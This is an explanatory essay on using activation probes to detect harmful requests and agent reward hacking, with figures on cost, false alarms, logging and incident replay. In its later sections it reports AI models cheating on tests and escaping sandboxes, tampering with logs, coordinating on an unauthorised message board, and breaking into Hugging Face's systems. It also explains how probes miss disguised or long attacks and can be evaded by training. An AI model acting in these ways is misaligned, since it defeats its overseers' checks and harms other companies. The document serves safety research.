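Anthropic's system checks answers as well as prompts. The first version used separate language models to do this. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that these models added 23.7% to the cost of inference and led the system to refuse 19 more of 5,000 sampled conversations (0.38%).

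*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that uses much less compute and is designed to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and updates a moving average at every token. If this average passes a threshold, a second classifier, built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the whole exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. For example, if the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is 1.65 − 1.80 = −0.15, so with a threshold of zero the answer would continue.

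Training a probe to judge an unfinished answer is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange. If a harmful exchange begins with a polite greeting, ordinary training pushes the probe to score the greeting as harmful too. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each position in the text a weight that grows exponentially with its score. If three positions have scores of −3, −3 and 2, the third gets about 98.7% of the weight, so the probe can treat the first two as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting concentrates the penalty on the highest-scoring position, where a false alarm would occur. The researchers also average scores over 16 tokens during training so that single spikes count for less.

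The probe detected known attacks nearly as well as the Haiku classifier but flagged more harmless scientific questions. Combining the two worked better than combining two language-model classifiers, because the probe and the Haiku classifier tended to make different mistakes. The probe also did better when it read every layer, missing about 1.4% of attacks. For the small Llama model, a probe on all 32 layers would still take only about 262,000 operations per token.

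The next table compares four versions of the system. In the last column, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative cost | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
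| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The reduction in compute is the clearest result. The refusal rate was low, but two of the systems without probes had lower rates. Comparing it with the 0.38% from 2025 exaggerates the improvement, since even the oldest type of system in the table refused only 0.073% of requests.

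The evidence for better protection is also fairly weak. If the new system were no more secure than the one in the first row, testers would have found about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. No attack got detailed answers to all eight questions in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing.

The refusal rate for the probe system comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic alongside the existing safeguards. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier. Cunningham and colleagues mention that OpenAI also uses two stages for some safeguards, though its first stage only identifies the topic.

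### Detecting when agents cheat

Probes can also check for misbehaviour by the model itself, such as reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it gets a high score on a task without doing what the task's designers wanted, for instance by finding the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect this while a model works. Goodfire sells interpretability tools for language models, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

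The researchers took two groups of simple artificial coding examples and subtracted the average activation of one group from that of the other, as in the steering method described earlier. To check what the resulting direction meant, they looked for the web text that activated it most strongly. One passage described computers designed to do well on speed tests but not in normal use. Another described a network that turned aerial photographs into maps and hid information in the maps that it would need later.

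Neither passage has much to do with the original coding examples, which suggests that the direction represents a general idea of gaming a test. But both passages are about cheating, so a probe based on this direction could confuse an agent that is cheating with one helping a user write about cheating, just as cyberattack probes confuse attackers with people who study security.

Goodfire found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of attempts by three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three sets of tasks. Its examples of reward hacking include copying a solution from memory and reasoning about hidden tests, so a stricter definition would give lower rates. The company also reports that its probes caught cases that a language model missed when reading the agents' written reasoning, and that the probes worked on data quite unlike their training examples.

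An outside test supports the claim that these models cheat, though it doesn't show how accurate the probes are. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* describes how Frontier Security, a US research firm, gave Kimi K3 a cybersecurity test in an environment meant to be isolated. The model could still send requests to the internet, and it used this access to download the test's reference solutions, which it gave as its answers.

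Agents produce far too much text for people to read. Goodfire mentions an Anthropic investigation of security incidents that covered 481 million transcripts. If each had 2,000 tokens and came from a model like the small Llama, the residual vectors would take up 252 PB, compared with 1.9 TB for one score per token.

### False alarms in a million requests

Google's rolling probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and missed 8.6% of short attacks. At these rates, if a million people each sent a chatbot one short prompt and 100 of them wanted help with a cyberattack, the probe would catch 91 attackers and flag about 7,000 innocent users, so only one alarm in 78 would be real.

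A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. When Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks less weight in choosing the threshold, the same type of probe flagged 0.21% of ordinary prompts and missed 16.7% of attacks. In the example, it would catch 83 attackers and flag about 2,100 innocent users, so one alarm in 26 would be real.

A second stage helps more. Suppose a larger classifier checks all the alarms from the first threshold, clears 95% of the innocent users and confirms 90% of the attackers. About 350 false alarms and 82 real ones would remain, so nearly one in five would be real. If the classifier misclassifies the same harmless prompts as the probe, it will clear far fewer innocent users.

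At the rates from Anthropic's test, the probe would send 55,000 of a million requests to the second classifier, and the system would refuse about 500. If 100 of the million requests were dangerous and the system refused them all, the other 400 or so refusals would be mistakes.

False alarms matter much less when the behaviour is common. If half of one million agent runs involve cheating, a probe that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the honest runs gives 450,000 correct alarms and 25,000 false ones, so about 95% of its alarms are correct. The same probe would be almost useless for finding 100 attackers among a million users, because it would flag about 50,000 innocent users along with 90 attackers.

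### Using the score as a trigger

A probe's score can also determine which activations to save, much as a trigger in a simulation determines when to save the full grid. The table shows how much data an operator would keep from a million conversations of 1,000 tokens each with the small Llama model.

| Saved data | Size |
|---|---|
| Residual vectors from every layer, all conversations | 262 TB |
| The same, for the 5.5% sent to a second classifier | 14 TB |
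| The same, for the 0.05% refused | 131 GB |
| One probe score per token, all conversations | 2 GB |
| One final score per conversation | 2 MB |

Unlike most simulations, a language model server can easily recover what happened before the trigger fired. It still has the conversation's tokens, so it can run them through the model again and save every activation from the beginning. For 1,000 tokens, this takes about 0.04 seconds on a GPU that does 400 trillion operations a second. Doing it for 55,000 conversations of that length would take 37 GPU-minutes.

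The operator can't tell from flagged conversations how many attacks the probe missed. A random sample of 1,000 conversations wouldn't help much either, since in the earlier example it would have less than a 1% chance of including any of the nine missed attackers. The operator therefore has to estimate the miss rate from test attacks, which may differ from real ones.

The trigger can also start an analysis that is too slow to run on every request. One candidate is the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic researchers developed in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). It starts from two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives an activation in place of a word and writes a short description of that activation. The second copy, cut off at the layer the activation came from,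 reads the description and tries to recreate the activation. Training rewards the first copy when the recreated activation is close to the original, so descriptions that leave out important information score badly.

The autoencoders reached an explained variance of 0.6 to 0.8, up from about 0.3 to 0.4 at the start of this training. They helped researchers investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. Their descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

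The descriptions can also be wrong. For a text about a royal dynasty, an autoencoder might produce a description that names a king the text doesn't mention. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. The researchers also tested whether the descriptions reflected information the model was using. In one test, Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". They changed the description to mention a mouse, converted both versions back to activations and steered the model with the difference. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

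Writing a 200-word description takes at least 200 forward passes through a model of the original size. For the small Llama model, that is at least 3.2 trillion operations for one activation, about 400 million times as many as a linear probe uses. Describing every token would take at least 200 times as much computation as processing the conversation itself. But if the server described only the ten highest-scoring tokens from each of the 500 refused conversations, the descriptions would total about a million words, equal to about 0.1% of the billion tokens in the million conversations.

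Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method mainly to examine models before release, when speed matters less. As a second stage for live traffic, it would be better suited to helping a person understand an alarm than to deciding by itself whether to refuse a request.

### New threats and new models

A probe responds only to what it learned to recognise from its training examples. A probe trained to detect cyberattacks, for example, may give a low score to a conversation about making a poison. Booth similarly writes in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that such methods reach only the thoughts that researchers have already catalogued.

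A thousand linear probes on one layer of the small Llama model would add only 0.05% to the computation. But each probe needs its own labelled examples, and the false alarms add up. If 100 probes each flag a different 0.1% of harmless requests, together they flag 10%.

Another option is to look for activations that are unusual in any way. The mean μ and covariance matrix C of ordinary activations are enough to calculate how unusual a new activation x is:

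(x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ)

This takes about 34 million operations at a width of 4,096, roughly 4,000 times as many as a linear probe but 0.2% of the forward pass. It needs no examples of harm, though many unusual requests are harmless. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested several ways of detecting anomalies in versions of Mistral 7B that it had trained to behave oddly. Methods based on activations were the most accurate, but getting good results on every task was hard.

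A probe can also fail on a familiar threat when the text looks different. The linear probe that averaged its scores missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of those in million-token prompts. Attackers can search for such weaknesses. Kramár and colleagues tested their detectors against publicly known tricks for getting past safeguards. Even the rolling probe, one of the best on this test, missed 2.4%, and an attacker who can try many times needs only one success.

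Changes to the model can also make a probe less accurate. A probe's weights correspond to particular directions in the activations, and further training can move the information to other directions. Operators can keep a set of labelled prompts, run them through each new version of the model and retrain the probe if its accuracy has fallen. This is easy for a model that changes every few months, but harder during training, when the weights change at every step. Goodfire hopes to monitor whole training runs for reward hacking, so it would need to check its probes regularly.

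The risk is greater if training uses the probe's score. Booth describes a later Goodfire method that penalises models when a probe detects cheating. The company says this sharply reduces cheating, though the tests used models about 1/300th the size of the largest ones. A model trained this way could learn to stop cheating or to cheat in ways the probe doesn't detect. Telling which happened requires a measure that wasn't used in training, such as a record of whether the model opened the answer file.

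### Replaying a conversation later

An investigator who has only the stored score for each token can apply a different threshold or combine the scores in a new way, but can't find out what else the activation contained or whether an unrelated word caused the alarm. To answer those questions, the investigator needs the activation itself, or the tokens and the model that processed them.

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 illustrates how an investigation can depend on access to the model. During internal cybersecurity tests, several OpenAI models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that OpenAI used only internally. Outside researchers therefore can't regenerate that model's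 activations on their own machines, even with complete transcripts.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the non-profit, which tests AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, reports in a summary of the investigation that about 1,200 agents in separate environments communicated through an unauthorised message board. The agents also tried to tamper with logs as part of an effort to make the test accept their cheating.

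Replay regenerates the correct activations only if the saved tokens are correct. If an agent deletes a sentence from its transcript, the model will compute different activations for everything after it during replay, and the change won't be detectable from those activations alone. The server should therefore save tokens somewhere the agent can't write to. A probe score saved separately during the original inference gives a partial check, since replaying the true tokens with the same weights should give nearly the same score.

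Even with a complete record, investigators can't answer some questions. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigations of such incidents should cover, among other things, whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs taught it to misbehave. Investigators have to put the model in new situations to study the first question, and may need checkpoints from before and after the training runs to study the second.

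Kimi K3 doesn't depend on one company in this way, because anyone can download and keep its weights. Its 2.8 trillion weights take up 5.6 TB at 2 bytes each. Storing them costs about $100 a month at the Google Cloud price used for the Gemma Scope estimate, although running the model takes several servers. A company could store an internal model's weights just as cheaply, but it also has to protect them from theft and decide who may run a model that has already broken into another company's systems.

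If the company deletes the weights, any activations saved when the alarm went off become the only detailed record of the model's internal state. Researchers could still train new probes on them if enough are labelled. They could use a natural language autoencoder to describe them only if it was built before the deletion, because its training starts from copies of the model.
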